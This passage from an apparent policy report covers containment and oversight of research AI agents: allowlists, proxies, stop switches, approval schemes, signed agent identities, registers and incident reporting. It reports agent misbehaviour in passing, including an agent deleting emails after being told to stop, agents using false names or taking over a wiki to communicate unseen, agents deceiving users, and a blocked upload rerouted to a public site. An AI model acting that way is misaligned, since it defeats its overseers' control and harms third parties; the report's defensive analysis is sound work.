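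The proxy can restrict the agent to retrieving pages. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode for OpenAI's coding agent that refuses requests to submit or delete something, even on approved sites. The mode also disables one type of connection because the proxy can't inspect its contents. It would stop an agent from submitting most web forms, including many police tip forms.

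Several coding products have such settings built in, but a setting's label may not show everything it allows. Amazon's coding agent Kiro offers three levels of internet access and a custom list. Kiro's *Internet Access* explains that even the strictest level lets the agent copy code from GitHub.

### Passwords, caps, saved pages and a stop switch

An agent can use a password without seeing it. The proxy stores the key to a weather database, for example, and attaches it to each request after the request has left the sandbox. This prevents the agent from accidentally publishing the key, as OpenAI's agents did at Vanderbilt. The hosted version of Codex takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's documentation, it makes passwords available only while the machine installs software, and removes them before the agent starts work. The agent then works offline unless the operator allows internet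 access. Hiding a key doesn't limit what an agent can do with the account, so the account should have as few powers as possible.

Caps limit how much an agent can do before anyone notices. A proxy can enforce a ten-second pause between requests to each site, however many subagents the model launches. If a lab pays its model provider in advance and turns off automatic top-ups, a forgotten agent will eventually stop when the credit runs out. A time limit is more predictable. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each involved at least ten hours of active work. A two-hour limit on a literature search would prevent such long runs with little downside, though the agent could still send a bad email in the first five minutes.

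For testing, a lab can replace the live web with saved pages. The closest tested example is a chemistry study, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), which ran an agent against a simulated instrument that returned a sample's stored measurement only after the agent had selected that sample. The agent and its software checks were the same as in a live experiment, and the 23 trials required no new measurements. A literature agent could be tested the same way on a folder of 500 saved papers. No third party would receive any traffic, and every trial would use identical pages. But the agent couldn't find a paper that nobody had saved, so this works better for testing a new model than for finding recent research.

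A stop switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A proper switch shuts down the agent's machine or cuts its connection, and the operator then revokes its passwords, but these steps can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

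### Why an instruction is not a control

Instructions only influence what a model tries to do, so an operator needs controls to determine what happens when it tries. In Irregular's tests, Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but the connection stayed open. An operator who wants an offline agent has to disconnect it and check that the connection is closed.

Instructions are still worth writing. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack stopped it in most of AISI's simulated runs, but the instruction failed too often to be an operator's only safeguard.

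### A worked example: the two-person lab

Suppose a lab consists of a scientist and a programmer. Their agent uses a hosted model to read papers, install Python packages and write analysis code. In plain words, its allowlist might contain:

- the model provider's address, because the agent can't run without it
- one scholarly index and two preprint servers, for finding and reading papers
- Python's package index, and the separate address that supplies the package files
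- GitHub and the address that supplies its files, for downloading code
- the documentation sites for the five or six tools the lab uses.

The agent can only retrieve data from these addresses, except for the model provider's, which also has to accept data from the agent. Everything else is blocked, including email and social media.

The lab also has to check the model provider's own search tools. These run on the provider's computers, so the pages they fetch don't pass through the lab's proxy. The lab can turn the tools off or, if the provider allows it, restrict them to the same list of sites.

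Several ordinary tasks would break:

| Task | What the lab can do instead |
|---|---|
| Reading a paper on its author's homepage or in a small journal | The agent collects the links, and a person downloads the papers or adds the site |
| Reading articles through the library's subscription | A person downloads them into a shared folder |
| Copying a project with Git, which sends a POST request even for a download | The agent downloads the project as a zip file |
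| Installing a package that fetches extra data from another site | A person checks that site and adds it |
| Searching a database that accepts only POST requests | The lab permits POST for that one address |
| Reporting a bug or emailing an author | The agent drafts the message, and a person decides whether to send it |

The lab wants the last task to fail, but the other failures are nuisances, and their causes can take a while to find. The sample allowlist in Vaughan's *Securing Codex CLI* (2026) includes Python's package index but not the address that supplies the files, so an agent limited to that list would probably find a package and then fail to download it. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a user had turned on access, chosen OpenAI's preset list and allowed every type of request, but the agent's connections still failed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code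 auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

Measured set-up times are hard to find, so these figures are estimates. They assume a programmer who has built a sandbox before:

- **Set-up:** about ten hours. The sandbox and proxy take four, the allowlist two, the passwords and caps two, and testing two, including a practice stop.
- **First month:** a little over four hours. The agent runs into two blocked sites each working day, and each takes five minutes to check. Reading the log and updating the software take another hour.
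- **Each later month:** under two hours, if the agent asks for about two new sites a week.

That comes to about 33 hours in the first year, or roughly 1% of two people's working time. A coding product's built-in settings might cut the set-up to an hour or two, but with less control over passwords and request rates. The lab may mind the lost nights more than the hours, since an agent that stops at a blocked site at 11 p.m. sits idle until morning. The lab can tell the agent to note the site and move on to other work.

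### Approving a whole campaign once

An allowlist can't screen out experiments or emails that aren't worthwhile, so a person has to approve some steps. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, tested a way to get that approval without constant interruptions. They work on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. Their agent ran an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, and looked for the reaction conditions that produced the most of a particular dye.

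Before the campaign, the researcher explains what is needed and the agent drafts limits covering the goal, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the number of measurements and the samples it may use. The researcher approves the limits once and separately switches on the agent's ability to act. The agent then chooses, runs and interprets measurements without asking again. Software checks each request against the limits before it reaches the instrument. The researcher can withdraw permission at any time, and an emergency stop overrides everything.

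In the live experiment, the agent worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results in that time. Over the whole experiment it made 465 tool calls, of which the checks refused or deferred 12. Most of the 12 were mistakes, such as requesting a sample already in the queue. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had switched the agent on, and after that refusal the agent posted its request in the project's chat room. This is good evidence that the checks catch ordinary mistakes, but there is little evidence here on whether they would stop an agent that works hard to get around them. Nobody used the emergency stop, so the live experiment did not test it.

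The approval step failed in a small way. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record without a new approval. This did no harm, but a small lab could easily change an allowlist the same way. An approval step needs a quick way to approve changes, or people will bypass it.

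The agent also worked differently with a larger budget. In the simulated trials, it typically reached the best sample around its seventh measurement, but when it had enough budget to measure all 28 samples, it went through them in order and reached the best one at its 21st. The researchers ran only one trial with that budget, so this may be chance. Still, a literature agent with a budget of 100 pages might choose pages more carefully than one with a budget of 5,000.

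The soil-sensor student could ask a supervisor to approve a similar campaign. It might allow 300 pages from listed sites, $40 in model fees and no messages, and end on Friday. Software can check all of these limits, but it can't check as easily whether an email to an author is fair. Someone should still read each email before it goes out, which is manageable if there are five.

### Approving every action

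Many coding agents have instead asked for permission before each command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers doing coding work were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

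Anthropic published these results to promote an alternative, software that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The software blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage somewhat, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to those lower stakes.

People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. Eighteen plain-language requests are much easier to judge than dozens of technical commands, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. The actions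 were also very different, and some participants may have approved the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it.

Yan also let one group write standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, though the comparison with other groups is imperfect because some participants joined later without random assignment. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A lab that doesn't want its agent to post anything should therefore choose "never" and leave "ask" for things it would sometimes permit.

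Many people respond to repeated approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired.

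Salerno and colleagues also want permission systems to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's work in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A person who had just refused an upload to one public site might be dismayed to see the agent try another.

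People seem to pay more attention when approving plans than when approving individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of the rejected plans must have been rejected over taste rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that requests approval for its plan and later for the finished code. A small lab could similarly approve the campaign at the start and, at the end, read whatever is about to leave the lab.

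Automated review of the steps in between is a reasonable addition for labs whose product offers it. When Anthropic's version blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code can return to asking for approval of each action. The automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the company recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

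### What can still go wrong

An agent can misuse a site it is allowed to visit. The two-person lab needs GitHub for its code, but AISI's agent approached strangers there under false names. A series of permitted actions can also add up to something the operator would have forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about approval steps, where a person who sees one action at a time may lack the information to judge it.

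Barriers can fail too, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach. The Center for AI Safety expects computer security will take years to become strong enough to contain AI reliably. A small lab can't fix this weakness, but it can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping interview transcripts and personal accounts out of the sandbox and installing security updates promptly.

### Should tests be sealed?

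In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in response to the summer's break-ins. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn*, 2026). The signatories want organisations that work with "cyber-capable" models to adopt much stronger containment immediately, and to "initially default to airgapping" these models (disconnecting them from the internet). They also propose an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models more access. AISI has moved in a similar direction by requiring a reason for each grant of internet access.

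Some security firms had already argued for controlled connections. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, told TNW (*AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches*, 2026) that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav has an interest here because Irregular sells such tests and its own misconfigurations let models reach real companies.

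Lahav's argument has some independent support. Some models in AISI's sealed simulations suspected that the situation wasn't real, and sealed tests can give misleading results if models behave differently when they detect a simulation. But a tester can make a simulation more realistic with saved copies of real sites, or recruit willing targets as the Northeastern researchers did. Both take the tester more work than opening a connection, but they avoid shifting the burden to strangers.

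Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber argues that "we can't put this genie back in the box", since models are already being tested on the internet whether anyone intended it or not. That is a good reason to prepare for accidents, but it does little to justify connecting more models. To detect trouble faster, OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models behave worryingly. Even that might be too slow for a case like Mythos 5's malicious package, which spread to other systems within about an hour.

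The two sides are closer than they first appear. The signatories ask for disconnection "in the short term" and expect standards for connected models to come later, while TNW describes the firms' proposal as controlled rather than open access. They disagree mainly about what testers should do until those standards exist.

### Does the letter apply to small operators?

Read literally, it applies to many of them. The signatories address "organizations developing, deploying, and testing cyber-capable AI models", and they neither exempt small organisations nor define "cyber-capable". A university lab that runs GLM-5.3 on its own server is arguably deploying such a model, since Epoch AI has shown that GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks. If the lab uses a hosted model, the provider could also be the one deploying it. The wording doesn't cover hobbyists, since they aren't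 organisations.

The signatories probably had testing organisations and AI companies in mind. One of them, David Lie of the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the concern was models "breaking containment during testing" (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Two other signatories, Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Varinia Bernales, are senior authors on the self-driving laboratory paper, whose agent could search the web. They apparently saw no conflict between that experiment and signing, although they may have run the experiment first.

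Another passage in the letter suits small operators better. The signatories want containment for every internet-connected model to balance the actions it permits against how unpredictable the model's behaviour is. The two-person lab's allowlist is a reasonable attempt at that. Disconnecting its agent completely would end the literature search and give little extra protection to people the agent already can't email. A lab that tests hacking skills doesn't have the same justification, and should follow the stricter advice until it can explain why a sealed test wouldn't be enough.

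## Should operators register their agents and report incidents?

Network limits sometimes fail, and people affected by an agent then need to know whom to contact. Signed identities could help them find honest operators with little added burden, and confidential reporting could reveal accidents that operators now keep to themselves. Licensing every operator is harder to justify, because people who want to avoid it can run a downloaded model.

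### Agents, projects and operators

A register could list agents, projects or operators. Suppose the soil-sensor student's agent overloads a small archive's server one night, and the archivist finds the traffic in the logs the next morning.

| Register of | What the archivist could find out | Who keeps the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, each with an identity that websites can check | That all the requests came from one agent, and where its operator publishes details about it | The operator, though websites and large networks may keep lists of agents they recognise | An operator can drop one identity and create another |
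| Projects, in an institution's files | Who on campus is responsible and can stop the agent | A university, funder or employer | Hobbyists have no institution |
| Operators, through a licence or a verified account | Usually nothing directly, but a court could obtain a name | A government agency or a model provider | Dishonest operators can stay off it, while honest ones hand over personal data |

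A project register would probably take the least work. The internet address in the archive's records leads to the university, whose IT office must then work out which of several thousand people was running an agent at 3 a.m. If the student had filed a short form, as biologists do when they register experiments with a biosafety committee, the office could find the project in minutes. Such a form would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun apparently had no institution to file it with.

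In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues propose giving an ID to each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, rather than to the model. The ID would link to information such as safety certificates and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system makes payments or contacts people, which fits the record of small operators' agents. Such an ID would have directed people annoyed by the AI Village's emails to Sage instead of Anthropic.

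A second paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or organisation legally responsible for them. It also covers incident reports and "rollbacks", which reverse what an agent has done. A rollback could restore a vandalised wiki page, but it could not give back the hour a scientist spent looking for a calibration file. Chan and colleagues recognised in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that people can run agents without a large company's help, and considered what cloud hosts and tool suppliers could do in such cases.

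### How an agent signs its requests

An agent can already state its name in every request, but any other program can use the same name. A working group at the IETF is designing a signature that impostors can't copy, under the name Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator's software creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check them, but can't use it to make new ones.
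2. The operator publishes the public key at a fixed address on a website.
3. Whenever the agent requests a page, the software adds three lines. One gives the address of the published key. Another lists what the signature covers, including the name of the site the agent is visiting and the time when the signature expires. The last is the signature itself.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key, so later checks are quicker.

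The site can then recognise the agent by the address of its key and admit, slow or block it. The agent keeps its identity if it moves to another server or the operator replaces the key. A small lab should keep the private key in its proxy, with its passwords.

A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a public "card" on which the operator states the agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. An archivist who found unusual traffic could compare it with the card before deciding whether to complain.

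The group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the September version is still a draft. Operators who adopt it now may have to change their software later, and many sites won't check the signatures.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that a site can't infer from this who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. A blocked operator can abandon the address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

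The signature must cover the site's name but need not cover the page, the type of request or any text the agent submits. With only this minimum, someone who intercepted a signed request to read a page could use the same signature to submit a form to the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and operators can prevent most such reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from the website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

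Sites can't learn much from a missing signature either, because most requests have none. As long as that is true, a site that blocked all unsigned traffic would lose nearly all its human visitors.

A bigger limitation for small operators' agents is that people who read an agent's messages usually don't see its signature, which goes to the website. GitHub could have checked a signature from MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh would still have seen the same blog post. Email has a comparable system, DKIM, which shows which domain sent a message. For a message from a free Gmail account, DKIM only confirms that it came from Google, which doesn't help the recipient find the operator. An agent that writes to people therefore needs to name its operator plainly in the message, in addition to any signature.

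### Wikipedia's register of bots

Wikipedia has required operators to register their bots for about 20 years. The operator first files a public request. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the request should describe the bot's task, whether the bot runs by itself and how fast it will edit, and the operator should show that the bot is harmless, useful and wanted. Anyone may comment, and according to Wikipedia's guide, the discussion covers whether editors agree with the task and whether the program is technically sound.

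On Wikipedia, a group of experienced volunteers authorises a trial of a new bot if the plan looks reasonable. On the site's bot policy talk page (2008), an editor complained that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, and suggested a speed limit for new bots. Another replied that trials usually stop after 50 or 100 edits, so speed hardly matters. A similar cap would suit research agents too. An operator could let an agent send ten emails, then read them and the replies before deciding whether it should send more.

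After a successful trial, the bot's account gets a "flag" that marks its edits as a bot's and lets people filter them out of the list of recent changes. Bots with no urgent task are supposed to make about one edit every ten seconds. An administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and the volunteers can withdraw their approval. The bot's page must name the account of its operator, who remains responsible for what the bot does. That account can be a pseudonym, so Wikipedia can hold operators responsible without knowing their legal names.

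TomWikiAssist, the agent that volunteers banned in March 2026, never went through this process. It ran on OpenClaw with a Claude model. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and that the agent admitted what it was when they raised the matter. It then gave, without being asked, what it claimed was its operator's full name. The editors could not tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. Some editors pointed out that the bot rules were written for fast, high-volume programs, while an agent can work at a human pace.

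The register therefore did not help detect the agent, but it made the decision to block it simple, because nobody had to prove that the articles were bad. In a blog post that Gizmodo quotes, the agent conceded that it had not filed for approval and called the block "fair", though it objected to the questions that followed.

On 19 March, editors reported another account, HermeneuticMind, a suspected agent that ignored warnings and hid its origin by connecting through home internet addresses. They blocked it too, but only after somebody noticed a pattern in its edits.

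Wikipedia's editors also tightened the rules on content. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the previous guideline prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new one bans AI from generating or rewriting articles, though Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) notes that contributors may still use it for copy-editing and translation. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, told AFP that agents could usefully alert human editors to obscure news instead of editing directly. A research agent could likewise suggest corrections on other sites for a person to check and make.

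Wikipedia's system depends on volunteers who know the site well and have the patience to read applications. Few websites have such volunteers, so the system is a good model for a university or a large platform, but not for a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki.

### Drones, a cheap scheme for hobbyists

The US began registering hobbyists' drones in December 2015. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charges $5 for three years, and one registration covers all the drones a hobbyist owns. Drones that weigh less than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt if people fly them only for fun. Owners register online in a few minutes and mark their registration number on the outside of the drone.

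Nearly 300,000 drone owners registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the first 30 days. By January 2018 the register had more than a million entries, of which 878,000 were hobbyists. These figures cover only people who complied, and nobody has a reliable count of those who didn't. The FAA also lacked the legal power to include hobbyists. One of them, John Taylor, won a case against it in May 2017, and the rule applied to hobbyists again only after Congress passed a law that December. An agency that wanted to register people's agents would probably need a new law too.

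The weight threshold exempted toys and was easy to check with kitchen scales. It also changed what companies sold. In 2019 DJI released a drone weighing 249 grams, just light enough to avoid registration. This arguably served the rule's purpose, because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone. A threshold for agents would similarly have to be something a hobbyist can check, such as whether the agent can send messages. Operators who removed that ability to avoid the paperwork would also make their agents less able to cause harm.

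In the drone register's first years, people couldn't identify a drone in flight, because nobody can read a small number on a drone 100 metres up. The FAA has since required most registered drones to broadcast an identifier and their location. The public can receive the signal, but only the FAA and the police can connect it to the owner's name. A register of agent operators would have the same problem without signed requests or labelled messages, because an archivist with a list of 100,000 names still wouldn't know which of them was responsible for last night's traffic.

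### Model providers as an indirect register

Companies that sell access to AI models already know who many operators are. Most customers pay by card, and in April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. A provider with such records can ban a person instead of just an account, and can identify an operator if a court orders it to.

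But a victim has to know which provider to ask. If the agent's program runs on the operator's own machine, the website records that machine's address and nothing from the company whose model the agent is using. MJ Rathbun's operator used several companies' models, so Shambaugh might have had to approach all of them, and none would likely have named a customer on request.

People can download a model without an account, so strict checks might push privacy-minded operators towards downloadable models. Providers have good reason to verify customers who, like AISI, want filters removed. But the safety gained by demanding a passport from everyone whose agent reads papers would not justify the loss of goodwill.

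### Privacy, outsiders and gatekeepers

A signed identity lets websites track what a lab is reading. A publisher could notice that one agent had opened every paper on a certain enzyme and guess what the lab was working on. Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to a role or company rather than a named person, and to replace keys regularly. Replacing the key alone doesn't prevent tracking, because the agent's published address stays the same. A lab could use a separate address for a sensitive project and retire that address when the project ends.

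Some research needs anonymity. A group that studies government censorship, or whether shops quote different prices to different customers, may get false results if its agent identifies itself. Meunier and Major say such an agent should not use the protocol. That seems right for an agent that only reads at a modest rate. The case for anonymity is much weaker if the agent posts or sends messages, because it is asking for strangers' time, and they should be able to find out who runs it. Researchers who need to hide that too are usually experimenting on people, and should go to an ethics committee first.

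Registration can also exclude people without an institution. Identity checks are the worst for this, since some people don't have an ID that the provider accepts. Signatures need only a published key. A domain name to host it costs roughly $10 to $15 a year, but the draft also allows a key file at an ordinary web address, so a page on a free hosting service might do. Wikipedia sets no formal minimum for bot operators, but its *Not ready to be a bot operator* explains that volunteers may quickly close a request from someone who doesn't know the site's customs. Newcomers can learn those customs by spending time on the site, which makes this barrier easier to overcome than a required university affiliation.

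Gatekeeping by large companies is the hardest of these problems to solve. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and both companies have a commercial interest in how websites treat bots. Anyone can sign requests without either company's permission, and any site can check a signature itself. But many small sites have no staff to make decisions about bots, so they leave them to a network like Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) describes BotBase, a directory of the bots and agents it tracks, which its large business customers can search. If Cloudflare classified a student's agent wrongly, the student might lose access to thousands of sites at once and would need to persuade a company they have no contract with. Public criteria and a way to appeal would help a good deal. Wikipedia already discusses bots in public, on a much smaller budget than Cloudflare's.

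### Who has to report an incident now?

In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it to exchange messages, making more than 15,000 edits. The company knew for weeks before the public did. Fortune (2026) found no US law that required it to disclose the case. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

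The EU AI Act's wording leaves companies some room to decide what to report. A code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, which Fortune gives as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages isn't clearly either. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

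US state laws set an even higher bar for mandatory reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even the Hugging Face breach arguably doesn't qualify. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports of security breaches and safety incidents, but Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes it as a duty for developers of the most advanced models.

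None of these rules would require a doctoral student to report anything. Extending them to small operators would also give regulators more reports than they could handle. According to TNW, the AI Office's enforcement unit has roughly 36 people, too few to investigate every unwanted email.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR has made the most detailed proposal. On 28 July 2026, it set out how outside researchers could investigate agents that defy their users' or developers' intentions (METR, *Updates*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether the model's training had encouraged the behaviour.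 They would need to run the model, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months.

METR's first inquiry at OpenAI was much narrower. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The scope excluded, among other things, OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes (METR, 2026).

METR's case rests partly on a catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 occurred in METR's own tests, 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

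The count of 44 cases can't be used as a rate or to compare companies. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, mainly because Anthropic publishes more. No case comes from a small operator, and a catalogue made from large companies' reports will always miss such operators.

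Searching public information is an alternative to waiting for operators to come forward. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses open-source intelligence to look for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own. This can find incidents that operators would never report, but only if somebody has posted about them. Automated collections also need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor based on news stories, with entries written by AI. It has two entries for the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (OECD, 2026) says it began in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, and anyone counting entries would count the incident twice.

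Better incident reports need information that only the operator has. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting relies too much on public data, which leaves out private records such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. A small lab can't search a model's training data, but it can save the agent's full record, its instructions, the model version and the list of tools. It could then send these to the model's provider, which is much better placed to find out why the model misbehaved.

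### Confidential reporting

Aviation has long had a way to get such records from people who fear blame. In December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

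The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

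Universities or a nonprofit could run a small incident-reporting system for research agents. As in aviation, it should be separate from anyone who can discipline the operator, so a campus conduct office or a funder would be a poor choice to run it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies combine and anonymise their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. The same protection would suit a four-person lab even better.

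It is difficult to give operators a reason to report incidents. Pilots report partly because it protects their licences, but hobbyists have no licence to lose. Universities could promise not to punish a student's first accident if the student reports it promptly. Model providers could treat a prompt report as a reason to restore a suspended account. Anonymous hobbyists who don't expect to be found would still gain little from reporting, so the scheme would mostly collect cases from universities, nonprofits and startups, though that would be a great improvement on having almost none.

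A confidential report also can't replace a message to the person affected. The archivist needs to know the same day whose agent is overloading the server and how to stop it. The people who run the reporting scheme can wait a week, and they don't need the student's name.

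## What would oversight in proportion to risk look like?

Proportionate oversight would let most research agents start on the day their operator fills in a one-page form. Only the few projects that could do lasting harm to strangers would need committee review and live monitoring. The scheme below draws on ethics review, biosafety, web crawling, network controls and registration, but the combination is this report's own and nobody has tried it.

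### Existing support for grading by risk

King argues for governing a system that summarises papers differently from one that can order materials and run chemical experiments. He would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how large the operation is and how much the system does by itself. He would let a system do more alone only after it has proved reliable under closer supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes human checks that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

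In finance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a register that grades each agent by how many steps it takes between human checks, how easily its actions can be reversed and how much it could affect if it failed. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review would belong in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both used the same model.

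Scientists also want limits, though they disagree about where. Ai2, a US nonprofit that builds open models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. Its *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* identifies five conditions for trusting an agent: scientists can check its work, it protects private data, it avoids bias, its actions are visible, and a person is accountable for the results. The interviewees thought scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, and they wanted enforced guidelines.

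EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the scientists interviewed drew the line on AI use in different places. One biologist wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI can discuss might obstruct research into political violence. That concern is a good reason to grade agents by what they can do rather than by the subject they research.

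Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and 17 people from an existing network can't represent scientists as a whole. They were also mostly concerned with reliable results and confidential data. A software maintainer who has to deal with an agent's messages might want different limits.

### Three questions

An operator can place a project in one of four tiers by answering three questions:

1. How far up the ladder of access can the agent go? Search results and public pages put it in Tier 1. Running downloaded software or browsing while logged in puts it in Tier 2, and write access puts it in Tier 3.
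2. Could it affect a third party in a way that nobody can reverse? If so, the project belongs in Tier 3 or higher. If everyone the agent can reach has agreed to take part and its effects are reversible, a project with write access can drop to Tier 2.
3. Can the model break into ordinary computer systems, and are its safeguards off? If both are true, the project moves up one tier. Downloaded models count as having no safeguards.

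Projects that set an agent to practise hacking or deception go straight to Tier 4.

An agent that runs software with an open internet connection counts as having write access, so limiting the connection to an allowlist brings the project down a tier. The second question also applies to some agents that only read. An agent that holds interview transcripts and can open any page belongs in Tier 3, because an instruction planted on a page could make it leak the transcripts.

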